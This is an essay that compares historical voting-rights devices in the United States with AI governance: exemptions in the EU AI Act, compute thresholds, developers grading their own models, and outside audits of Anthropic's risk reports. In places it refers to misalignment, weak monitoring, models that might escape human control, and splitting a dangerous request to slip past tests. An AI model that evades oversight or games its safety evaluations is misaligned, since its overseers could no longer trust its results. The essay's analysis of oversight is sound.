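Republicans in Oklahoma thought Black voters held the balance of power there, and they asked President Taft's administration to act, but it declined. Local federal attorneys then prosecuted two election officials, Frank Guinn and J. J. Beal, for conspiring to keep Black citizens from voting in 1910, and a jury convicted them. The case reached the Supreme Court, where the newly formed National Association for the Advancement of Colored People filed a brief by Moorfield Storey. Storey wrote that if "an ingenious scrivener" could defeat the Constitution by careful phrasing, its protections for Black citizens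 were "not worth the paper on which they are written".

The officials' lawyers replied that the clause did not mention race, and that judges should not ask why a state had adopted a voting rule or how it would work in practice. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the federal government conceded most of this. It accepted that a literacy test was lawful by itself, and it objected to the date in the clause rather than asking the Court to examine motives or to strike the clause down for its results alone.

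In January 1866 most states let only white men vote. Solicitor General John W. Davis argued that Oklahoma's clause, which depended on who could vote at that time, brought those states' racial bans into its constitution. He said the clause would have been harmless if Oklahoma had chosen 1871, because the Fifteenth Amendment would already have removed the word "white" from the old laws.

Chief Justice Edward White agreed, and no justice dissented. He found no reason why fitness to vote should depend on the situation in 1866, and no "peculiar necromancy in the time named". He held that the standard rested on "no discernible reason other than the purpose to disregard the prohibitions" of the Fifteenth Amendment. He could infer this purpose from the text, without any speeches or journals.

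The Court then had to decide whether the literacy test could stand without the exemption. White said that judges should normally keep a lawful provision when they strike down an unlawful one beside it. But Oklahoma had expressly ordered that the exempt men should never have to take the test, and removing only the exemption would have made them take it, so the Court struck down the whole amendment.

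On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Myers v. Anderson* (1915), a case from Annapolis. A 1908 Maryland law had limited voting in city elections to three classes: taxpayers with at least $500 of assessed property, naturalized citizens and their adult sons, and men who could vote before January 1, 1868, and their "lawful male descendants". Three Black citizens, Anderson, Howard and Brown, sued the registration officers who had turned them away. Anderson himself would have qualified in 1868 if he had been white, as would Howard's grandfather and Brown's father. All three won damages, and the Court upheld the awards, although it assumed that the property class was valid by itself.

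Louisiana's 111 Black registrants had claimed the exemption through white fathers. In Annapolis, the word "lawful" would have excluded any son whose parents were not married.

### Who gained from the ruling

Pildes argues that *Guinn* did little to enfranchise Black voters and mainly extended disfranchisement to white men who could not meet the remaining requirements. He thinks the Court was willing to act because the case was easy. Even supporters of grandfather clauses considered them almost transparently unconstitutional, the federal executive was prosecuting, and the justices could strike down the text without supervising any registrar.

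His account fits Louisiana better than Oklahoma. In Oklahoma, the ruling struck down the literacy test along with the exemption, though the state soon passed a replacement law that lasted until *Lane v. Wilson* in 1939. Louisiana had closed registration under the clause 17 years before the ruling, and the number of Black voters on its rolls kept falling, to 598 in 1922.

If a court removes only the exemption in the imaginary county, 250 white men lose the vote. The Black share of voters rises from 25 to 31 percent, but the number of Black voters stays at 333.

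Similarly, when an auditor finds an unjustified exemption in an AI rule, removing it makes the rule apply to more systems. But if the test is poor, more systems will merely pass a poor test.

### Asking the same question of AI rules

*Guinn* suggests asking of any exemption whether its dividing line has a reason other than letting someone escape the duty. One way to investigate, based on Davis's thought experiment, is to move the line slightly and see whether the stated reason still holds and who loses the exemption.

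AI rules need some exemptions. A company that built its product before a law existed could not have designed it to comply. Retesting every old system at once might cost more than it is worth, or overwhelm the few qualified auditors. Customers who have bought a system also need to know whether they may keep using it. A legislator could support exemptions for any of these reasons without wanting unsafe systems to escape scrutiny.

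A cutoff date is also not invalid just because it could have been slightly earlier or later. A legal deadline for products, for example, can be valid even though nothing about a product changes on that date. White objected that nobody could explain why Oklahoma chose a date anywhere near 1866, except by reference to the Fifteenth Amendment's ban.

### Deadlines in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with duties starting in stages. The rules for new general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots) began to apply on August 2, 2025. *Article 111, EU AI Act* (2024) gives developers of models already on the market by then until August 2, 2027 to comply.

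"High-risk" systems include those used in sensitive areas such as hiring and those used as safety components in products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for these systems, leaving the following timetable.

| Duty | Starts for new systems | Systems already on the market |
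|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Must comply by August 2, 2027 |
| Marking AI-generated content | August 2, 2026 | Had to comply by December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses | December 2, 2027 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Exempt until a significant design change |

High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if nobody changes them.

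An obvious, ordinary reason for the postponement is that companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards, most of which did not exist. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first relevant standard only in October 2026. As White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains, legislators had separated the AI changes from a larger package and fast-tracked them so that the new dates would take effect before the old one arrived, which they did with six days to spare.

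Not all critics of the delay want stricter rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendment only delayed them. The delay applies to every developer of a given kind of system, so it is not much like a grandfather clause.

The open-ended exemption for existing high-risk systems is more like a grandfather clause. Under the amendment, once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. A company that sells the first copy of its hiring software on November 30, 2027 could still be selling identical copies to private employers in 2035. A rival that launches the same design a week later must meet every requirement from the start. As in Louisiana, a claim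 made before a deadline gives a lasting right, which here extends from the first copy to later ones.

Davis's method helps separate the sound part of this exemption from the rest. If legislators moved the cutoff back to July 2024, when the EU published the Act, the exemption would still protect companies that had designed their systems without knowing the rules, but not those that launched in late 2027, after more than three years' warning. Fair notice cannot justify exempting the later group. Cost and legal certainty are still relevant, since regulators may not want to reopen the approval of an unchanged product, but they hardly justify an exemption with no end date.

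Any developer can qualify for the AI exemption by launching before the deadline, whereas Oklahoma's depended on ancestry. The AI exemption is also less lasting, because AI products change often and a significant redesign brings the full duties into force. A company could, however, put off a needed safety redesign to avoid certification. An end date for private buyers, like the one for public authorities, would remove most of that incentive.

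The amendment also changes a line based on status. A component can count as a safety component, and so as high-risk, if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, and the provider decides that purpose. The definition also covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property, so a company can't escape the duty just by describing its braking software as a convenience feature. Because this second part depends on what would happen if the brakes failed, it keeps the first from failing the *Guinn* question.

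### Compute thresholds and internal use

Some AI laws exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra testing, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate that number before training begins, and a regulator can check it against hardware records. The threshold also exempts small companies whose models are unlikely to be among the most capable. These reasons would equally support a threshold of 2 × 10^25, so the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary but not suspicious.

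A threshold can lose its justification as methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much compute to reach a given ability level. A model that takes 6 × 10^25 operations today would take 2 × 10^25 next year and about 0.7 × 10^25 the year after, which would put it below the threshold with the same abilities. Through no fault of the drafters, the threshold would no longer identify the models they were worried about. The Act lets the European Commission adjust the threshold and designate capable models below it, and the Commission will need to use these powers for the threshold to keep serving its purpose.

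A developer's own conduct can also raise the question. A company that stops training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations may have run out of money or found the model good enough. But if its records show that it planned a longer run and stopped early only to avoid the tests, it has used the threshold to escape the duty. Even then, the smaller model might be safer, so the auditor would still have to measure what it can do.

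The AI Act mostly regulates systems and models that companies put on the market or into service. An employer that builds hiring software for itself falls under the high-risk rules because "putting into service" includes own use. But for general-purpose models, the Act's preamble exempts a developer's use of its own model for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

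The usual reason for exempting unreleased models is that product law protects the people a product reaches, and a prototype reaches almost nobody. This justifies exempting a model that a few engineers try out for a week, but it is a poor reason to exempt one that a company runs for months with access to its networks and uses to write the code for its successor. Thieves could steal such a model, or it could interfere with outside computers, even if the company never sold it. California's 2025 law on the most powerful models, SB 53, addresses this by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to a state office.

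An internal-use exemption would clearly fail the *Guinn* question if a company kept a model off the market to avoid testing but used it internally at full scale for work that could cause the same harm. The distinction between internal and external use would then be unrelated to the danger.

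## Verdicts left to an interested examiner

Oklahoma had to write down who was exempt from its reading test, which gave the Supreme Court a text to strike down. Other rules needed no written exemption to favor white applicants, because they let the registrar decide who had passed. Many AI audit criteria also depend on someone's judgment, and that person often works for the developer or for an assessor the developer picked.

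### The registrar's choices

The understanding clauses of Mississippi (1890) and South Carolina (1895) let a man who could not read register by explaining a passage of the constitution to an official's satisfaction. An honest official could have used the clause to register intelligent men whom nobody had taught to read, most of whom were Black. But Senator Tillman told South Carolina's delegates that the clause contained "no particle of fraud or illegality" and was "just simply showing partiality, perhaps". The delegates laughed, according to the record the U.S. Supreme Court quotes in *Katzenbach*.

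The clause had mainly helped white men qualify to vote, but later versions made it an extra requirement that mainly kept Black citizens from voting. Louisiana from 1921, and Mississippi from the 1950s, required applicants to interpret a passage even if they could read it.

The registrar controlled every step of the exam, including which passage an applicant was given and who got help. In Panola County, Mississippi, the registrar asked Black applicants to interpret a provision about the rate of interest on the "Chickasaw School Fund", while registrars often gave white applicants an easy version or no test at all. One Alabama registrar filled in the entire form for a white man who had never finished first grade.

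Registrars then marked the answers. A Louisiana registrar passed a white applicant who interpreted the state constitution by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH", presumably an attempt at "freedom of speech". In Forrest County, Mississippi, the registrar rejected six Black applicants with college degrees, three of whom also had master's degrees.

These examples are the most striking in a large body of evidence, but the practice was common. By 1966, 26 of the Justice Department's voting suits in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi had reached final judgment. The courts found discrimination in the running of the tests in all 26, and a widespread "pattern or practice" of it in almost all. The Department chose where to sue, so these rulings do not prove that every registrar in those states cheated.

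Some states also required good character or good morals. The Court called this vague requirement "an open invitation to abuse" because a registrar could apply it as he liked. A reading test at least leaves an answer that someone else can check later. Voucher rules gave the decision to existing voters by requiring one of them to vouch for each applicant. Where almost no Black citizens were registered, a Black applicant usually had to find a white voter to vouch for him, which the Court found virtually impossible.

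A rejected applicant had a formal right to appeal. South Carolina's 1895 constitution let him take his case to a state court, which had to hear it afresh, and Alabama's gave him thirty days to petition the circuit court. But a tenant farmer would have had to sue a white official before a white judge. David Ryanes did so in Louisiana, and the judge in his case had helped write the rules. A judge hearing an appeal also had no fixed standard for checking what the registrar considered a reasonable interpretation.

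The Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's interpretation test in *Louisiana v. United States* (1965). Justice Hugo Black called it "not a test but a trap" and objected both to the unlimited power the law gave registrars and to how they had used it. Later that year Congress authorized federal examiners to register voters in some counties.

### Louisiana parishes with and without the clause

Court cases describe what registrars did to particular applicants, but not how much this changed the rolls. Keele and colleagues measured the effect using Louisiana registration rates from the end of Reconstruction to the present. They tracked the rates as the state changed its rules, then studied the understanding clause separately.

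Louisiana suits the question because its registrars did not all use the clause, although it was state law. According to evidence in the 1965 case, registrars in at least 21 of the 64 parishes began to apply it in the mid-1950s. Keele and colleagues found a drop of nearly 30 percentage points in Black registration where registrars used it. In a parish with 1,000 Black adults, a drop of that size would have cut the number registered from 400 to about 100.

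Two comparisons support this result. Parishes that did not use the clause show statewide changes, such as any surge of interest before an election. White registration barely changed in the parishes that used it, which helps rule out local changes that would have affected everyone, such as shorter office hours.

But registrars chose whether to use the clause, and they probably used it where white residents were most alarmed by Black voting. Those residents also had other ways to prevent it. In the same years, segregationist groups called Citizens' Councils challenged names on the rolls, and registrars struck off thousands of Black voters. An exam for new applicants cannot shrink a roll unless someone first removes existing voters and makes them apply again. These purges therefore probably account for part of the 30 points, with the clause keeping people from getting back on. The study, which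 covers only one state, is strong evidence of what hostile officials can do with discretion but weaker evidence of what the clause did alone.

### Finishing the worked example

In the imaginary county, an honestly administered reading test leaves 333 Black voters. Suppose the registrar passes only one in ten of these literate men but every white man, including the 250 who cannot read.

| | Black voters | White voters | Black share |
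|---|---|---|---|
| Reading test, honestly marked | 333 | 750 | 31% |
| Reading test, white men exempt | 333 | 1,000 | 25% |
| No reading test, registrar passes one Black man in ten | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Reading test, registrar passes one literate Black man in ten | 33 | 1,000 | 3% |

Even without a reading test, this registrar's discretion would cut the Black share of the electorate to 9 percent, far below the 25 percent that the reading test leaves when white men are exempt. It would also exclude no white voters and need no grandfather clause. The reading test still helps him because he can record it as a respectable reason for turning someone away.

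The rate of one in ten is invented, but it is not far from what happened in Mississippi. If a third of the Black voters registered there in 1890 could read, an honestly administered test would have left about seven times as many Black voters on the rolls as there were in 1892. The poll tax and the residence rule caused some of the loss, and the earlier rolls may have been inflated.

### When a developer judges its own model

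An auditor can count refusals, but when a criterion requires "sufficient" safeguards, someone has to decide what is enough. The AI Act exempts existing high-risk systems until they undergo a "significant" design change, and the company making the change is the first to judge whether it is significant. New York City's audit law for hiring software even lets employers judge whether the law applies to them.

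Safety reports by AI developers contain many such judgments. The August 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is low. The argument relies on claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" and "Threat modeling is sufficient", where threat modeling means working out how a model could cause harm. Anthropic had rated the overall risk "very low" in its previous report, and it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support that rating. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi interprets the company's safety framework as relying on flexibility and a "strong argument", and so ultimately on trust.

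The report includes a section in which Claude reviews the case for its own safety. Claude's review deserves little weight, but Anthropic also asked for outside reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the argument on behalf of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

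The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They relied much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

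The difference in reasons matters because models are improving quickly. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much damage, the verdict may be wrong for its successor, even if the developer follows the same procedures.

The terms of the review limit what can be concluded from it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback and kept all its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear, but when a developer holds a veto, the public cannot tell whether the reviews it sees are typical.

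### Blanks, thresholds and choice of words

An earlier METR review found a small case of uneven marking, in which Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative. The survey, about how people used the model, was part of the evidence in a February 2026 report. Anthropic argued there that the risk of catastrophe from its current models automating research and development was very low. In its review, published in May, METR (2026) also criticized the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

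An examiner can bias a verdict without cheating. Whoever compiles the results decides what a blank means, and someone who expects a reassuring answer may read a blank as reassurance. Southern registrars biased their verdicts deliberately, overlooking serious errors by white applicants and rejecting Black applicants for trivial ones.

A developer can also choose between two accurate descriptions of the same result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report on how much AI was speeding up its research. The public version said the speedup was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have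 told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic had some reason for its wording, because it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Still, the public version was more reassuring than the private one.

When a model is near a threshold, whether its developer has met its own criterion can depend on judgment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two examiners with much the same evidence could thus disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed, and under a company's own framework, the company's verdict prevails.

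### Payment, access and withheld evidence

METR had better terms for its larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers. METR could say publicly where Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Even so, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

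Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A regulator worried about an AI race might well accept that serious reason. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers learned METR's conclusions but had to trust its judgment on the evidence behind them.

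Payment can influence an assessor, and METR does some of its work without it. METR (2026) reports that its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 was done under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR (2026) describes the same terms for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November. An unpaid assessor doesn't depend on the developer for a fee, but it can still lose access to the developer's models.

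The scope of such an evaluation is easy to misread. METR ran five tasks over ten business days to judge how Opus 5.5 might affect AI research. It said it had not tried to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. A hurried customer who sees that an independent group evaluated the model could easily assume that the group had verified compliance.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would disqualify many of these staff. He adds that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

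The point about revocable authority is hard to answer. The social ties are also a concern, although METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's evidence. In October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team. Unlike in the misalignment review, Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis, but it can still end the arrangement.

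Letting a developer choose its assessor can distort the result even when every assessor is honest. Suppose each of five assessors has a 20 percent chance of approving an unsafe model by mistake, and their mistakes are independent. If a regulator assigns one at random, the model has a 20 percent chance of approval. If the developer can try all five and publish only a favorable report, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 percent. Real assessors would probably share some blind spots, so trying several would help the developer less.

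### What audit reports leave out

Readers can allow for an assessor's interests only if they know about them. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. Each report got 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered each of nine items.

The reports explained fairly well what they tested (average score 1.25) and how they tested it (1.15). They scored only 0.35 on the auditors' access and resources, and 0.15 on integrity, which covers how the auditors were selected and paid. Only three reports gave any details about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details tended to be about the people who took the tests as a human comparison group, not the main auditing team. None specified what changes to a system would make its results out of date.

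The rules did not require much more. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies. Eight called for disclosures about the integrity of the process, and only two for disclosures about auditors' access and resources.

These scores are coarse, and they measure disclosure rather than the quality of the audits. A report that admitted it had no outside review and justified that choice could get full marks for that item. METR's 2026 reports disclose much of what was missing from the earlier sample, including payment, editing rights and redactions. Staufer and colleagues propose a standard "audit card" that would cover all nine items. They acknowledge that small auditors may not have time to fill it in, and that someone would still need to check whether the answers were true.

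### The case for expert judgment

A fixed test would take away the examiner's discretion, but Gaston County's fixed and fairly marked test still excluded people whom the county's schools had failed to educate properly. A fixed test also would not have caught the user in the poison example who splits one dangerous request into eight ordinary ones. A skilled tester who can follow up on a suspicious answer might catch that user.

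Judgment is especially hard to avoid where the science is unsettled. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether they simply trained their models to do well on them. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks companies' safety claims are still too imprecise for an auditor to verify or disprove. She would rather investigators form their own hypotheses, look for evidence however they can, and publish as much of it as possible.

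Readers would then have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could judge the reasoning themselves. They could also tell which evaluators were competent, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that trade secrets will limit what investigators can publish. METR, for example, did not publish its prompts or code for one of its own investigations. Her argument is persuasive, but it depends on the company allowing the evidence to be published, and the redactions six weeks later show how much a company may withhold.

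### Records that expose uneven grading

The Justice Department proved its cases against registrars by comparing files. The Civil Rights Act of 1960 gave it access to local voting records, and staff sometimes spent as many as 6,000 hours on the records for a single suit. The evidence they looked for has close equivalents in an AI audit.

| Registrar's files | Audit files | What a comparison could reveal |
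|---|---|---|
| The passage each applicant had to explain | Every test anyone ran, including those they dropped | Easier tests for favored systems |
| The applicant's answer | Full model outputs and raw scores | Different marks for similar answers |
| The handwriting on the form | Drafts, edits and redactions, with the name of whoever asked for each | Help that changed the result |
| The decision and the reason for it | The pass mark, the date someone set it, and the verdict | A standard that moved after the results came in |

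A few comparable files can be enough to show discrimination. Suppose an investigator finds 40 equally good answers, 20 by white applicants and 20 by Black applicants, and the registrar passed all 20 white applicants but only 2 Black applicants. If the registrar had ignored race in giving out those 22 passes, a split this lopsided would happen about once in 600 million times. The investigator does not need to know what the registrar was thinking or define exactly what counts as a good interpretation, as long as someone can judge the answers to be equally good without knowing who wrote them.

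An AI auditor often has only one developer's model to examine, so it may have no equivalent of a second applicant to compare it with. A regulator could give an assessor evidence from several developers with the names removed, and include some models with known faults. It could also compare how one developer treats favorable and unfavorable results. If a company reran nine of its ten failed safety tests but none of its ten passed ones, the reruns would make its record look better even if it marked every test honestly. An outsider could detect this only if the company had to keep the failed runs and let the outsider see them.

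## Rules rewritten by the party they restrain

The Justice Department could compare applicants' files and persuade a court to order a registrar to grade Black and white applicants by the same standard. The state legislature could then give the registrar a different exam to administer. Southern states had been responding to court defeats with new rules since 1915, and in some cases the courts took decades to strike those rules down. AI developers have a similar power because several recent laws let them write and revise the safety rules they must follow.

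### Twelve days in Oklahoma

*Guinn* struck down Oklahoma's literacy test and grandfather clause on June 21, 1915. The legislature passed the state's first general registration law on February 26, 1916. Judge Lewis quoted the law's main sections in *Lane v. Wilson* (1938), a federal appeals court opinion.

Anyone who had voted in the general election of November 1914 received a registration certificate without applying. All other qualified citizens had to apply between April 30 and May 11, 1916, or by June 30 if they had been ill or away. The law set no condition about race, ancestry or reading. As the Supreme Court later read the law, a citizen who was qualified in 1916 and did not apply in time could never vote in Oklahoma again.

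The grandfather clause was still in force in November 1914, so the people who received automatic certificates were almost all white. The new rule excused them from a deadline, much as the old one had excused them from a reading test.

Lane, a Black citizen, had lived in the village of Red Bird since 1908. He applied to register in October 1934 and testified that the registrar refused because "the higherups" had told him not to register any Black people. The registrar denied saying so. Lane sued for $5,000 three days later, and the trial judge ruled for the officials.

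Lane lost again on appeal. Lewis accepted that no Black citizens had voted in 1914, but some white citizens had not voted that year either, and they had faced the same twelve days. He saw nothing discriminatory in the wording.

In *Lane v. Wilson* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision. The Court noted that white voters whom the unconstitutional clause had put on the 1914 lists could vote for life without doing anything, while Black citizens whom it had kept off them had at most twelve days to claim a right that the state had wrongly denied them. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Fifteenth Amendment forbade "sophisticated as well as simple-minded" discrimination.

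When the Court ruled, the law was 23 years old and had governed six presidential elections. A man who missed the registration window at 21 was by then 44. Lane's suit took four and a half years.

### The Texas white primary

A primary is an election in which a party's voters choose its candidates. In Texas, the Democratic candidate almost always won the general election, so anyone shut out of the Democratic primary had no real say in who took office. Between 1927 and 1953, the Supreme Court considered four ways of keeping Black voters out of that primary or making their votes in it ineffective.

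| Device | Who excluded Black voters | What the Supreme Court did |
|---|---|---|
| Law of 1923 | The legislature | Struck it down, March 1927 |
| Law of June 1927 | The party's state committee, with power from the legislature | Struck it down, May 2, 1932 |
| Resolution of May 24, 1932 | The party's state convention | Upheld it in 1935, rejected it in 1944 |
| County club founded in 1889 | A private association of white voters | Ruled against it, May 1953 |

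The 1923 law explicitly barred Black voters from Democratic primaries, providing that "in no event shall a negro be eligible" to take part. L. A. Nixon, a Black voter from El Paso, sued the election judges who turned him away, and won in *Nixon v. Herndon*.

The legislature repealed the law within three months, declaring that the ruling had created an emergency. The replacement did not mention race. It let each party's state executive committee set the qualifications for party membership, and the Democratic committee promptly limited its primaries to "white democrats". Nixon tried to vote in July 1928, and the judges refused him again.

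The officials' lawyers argued that the Constitution restrains states, and that a party was a private body as free to choose its members as a golf club. Justice Benjamin Cardozo (1932), in *Nixon v. Condon Court Opinion*, replied that for Nixon the result was "no different from what it was" the first time. But the Court decided the case, five to four, on the narrow ground that the committee got its power from the legislature and so was acting for the state. Any power the party itself had to exclude people belonged to its convention, which had never voted to use it.

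Twenty-two days later, the convention voted to use it. In *Grovey v. Townsend* (1935) the Court unanimously accepted the result, because the convention had acted without direction from any statute.

Nine years later the Court reversed itself in *Smith v. Allwright*. Justice Stanley Reed (1944) wrote that Texas law fixed the date of the primary, the form of the ballot and the duties of the people who ran it, which made the party an agent of the state. He doubted that "so slight a change in form" as the move from committee to convention should have changed the outcome. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, wrote that nothing had changed since 1935 except the names of the parties to the suit, and that such reversals made the Court's rulings like a train ticket "good for this day and train only". He had a point about consistency, but following the 1935 ruling would have left the exclusion in place.

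South Carolina responded by repealing all its laws on Democratic primaries, so that nobody could call the party an agent of the state. A federal appeals court rejected this too. Pildes reports that Mississippi's legislature limited primaries to voters who agreed with the party's principles. The party's committee then defined those principles to include opposition to federal laws against lynching and poll taxes.

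The last Texas case concerned the Jaybird Democratic Association of Fort Bend County. Every white voter on the county's list was automatically a member. The Jaybirds held their own vote in May, and the winners entered the official Democratic primary in July. Black citizens could vote in that primary, but the Jaybird winners usually ran unopposed. The association's president testified that it held the May vote to exclude Black citizens.

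In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Terry v. Adams* (1953), Justice Hugo Black wrote that a state could not permit "any device that produces an equivalent of the prohibited election". Only two other justices joined his opinion. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but found the case difficult, because the Fifteenth Amendment restrains states and Texas had no formal role in the Jaybirds' vote.

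The Jaybirds had been choosing the county's officials since 1889, so they did not form their club in response to *Smith*. The club survived the earlier rulings because each concerned a different body. Ending the exclusion of Black voters from Texas primaries took four Supreme Court victories over 26 years.

### Equal strictness in Forrest County

On April 10, 1962, a federal appeals court ordered equal treatment of applicants in Forrest County, Mississippi, where the registrar had rejected six Black applicants with college degrees. Registrars had to give Black applicants the same help they had given white applicants and overlook the same kinds of errors on their forms.

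The legislature then changed the standard for everyone. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *Katzenbach*, applicants had to complete the form without help or error. They also had to show good moral character, and members of the public could challenge them.

None of this mentioned race, and a registrar could in principle have applied it evenly. But most white adults were already on the rolls under the lenient standard, while most Black adults had yet to apply. Suppose the imaginary county has 1,000 white voters and 33 Black voters, and the other 967 Black adults now apply.

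| Standard for new applicants | Black voters | White voters | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old lenient one, which everyone passes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| A strict one, which a fifth pass | 226 | 1,000 | 18% |

The court had ordered the registrar to be as lenient with Black applicants as he had been with white ones. The legislature then required him to be equally strict with all applicants, but white voters who had registered under the lenient standard stayed on the rolls.

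The federal government challenged the new rules in a suit against the whole state. The complaint also attacked a 1960 law that let registrars destroy registration records, according to *United States v. State of Mississippi* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 1964). Also in 1960, Congress had ordered registrars to keep those records, which were the government's best evidence.

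The district court dismissed the suit in March 1964. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling a year later, as the Civil Rights Digital Library's *United States v. Mississippi interrogatory answers* notes, but the government had still not had its trial. In May 1965 the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (1965) reported that Mississippi was still denying Black citizens the vote. That August, more than three years after the order in Forrest County, Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, which suspended the tests and made states like Mississippi get approval before using new voting rules.

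### Why the drafter keeps the advantage

In all three states, the losing side could draw on the court's reasons when it wrote the next rule. Judges make this easy when they decide as little as possible, though such restraint is usually a virtue. Cardozo's opinion was almost a set of instructions, because it explained that the committee lacked a power the convention might have. The convention acted within the month.

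Challengers had to start over with each new rule. They needed a new plaintiff, or the same one turned away again, and fresh evidence, and the case usually went through two or three levels of court. A ruling against the old rule proved little about the new one. Lewis knew of *Guinn* when he upheld the registration law, but he treated that law as a separate question.

The state could also keep using the rule while the case continued. Texas held its regular primaries in the summer of even-numbered years. The two replacement rules followed the rulings of March 1927 and May 1932 so quickly that no regular primary was held between either ruling and the new rule. A plaintiff who won might collect damages from a few election judges, but nobody reran the elections.

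The officials had little to lose from delay and knew how to cause it. Some defied court orders or closed their registration offices, which froze the rolls. In Dallas County, Alabama, the Justice Department spent four years in court and won two findings of widespread discrimination. In that time the number of registered Black voters rose from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black adults. At that pace, registering the rest would have taken more than 250 years.

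The drafters did lose some control when they substituted one rule for another. Each new rule in Texas gave the state a smaller formal role, and South Carolina had to give up legal control of its primaries. Pildes considers the white primary cases more significant than *Guinn*, although he thinks their main practical effect was to push states back to literacy tests they had barely been using. A state with several working devices could lose one and still keep Black citizens from voting.

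### Laws that let developers write the rules

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have required the largest AI developers to have safety frameworks, but have mostly let the developers decide what is safe enough.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

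| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Must cover listed topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards and security; the developer sets the thresholds | Largely follows SB 53 | Must cover four named kinds of risk, set measurable risk levels and justify them; the developer proposes the levels |
| Changes | Publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | Largely follows SB 53 | Record what changed and why, and send the regulator the new version within five business days |
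| Disclosure | Publish the framework, with some redactions, and a summary of risk assessments for new models | Largely follows SB 53, with faster reporting of safety incidents | Give the regulator the full text, and the public a summary where needed |

The RAISE Act was stricter when it passed the legislature in June 2025. That version would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, which has no such ban.

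Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason. Texas also gave a reason when it declared an emergency in 1927. Publishing a change lets critics object to it but does not prevent it.

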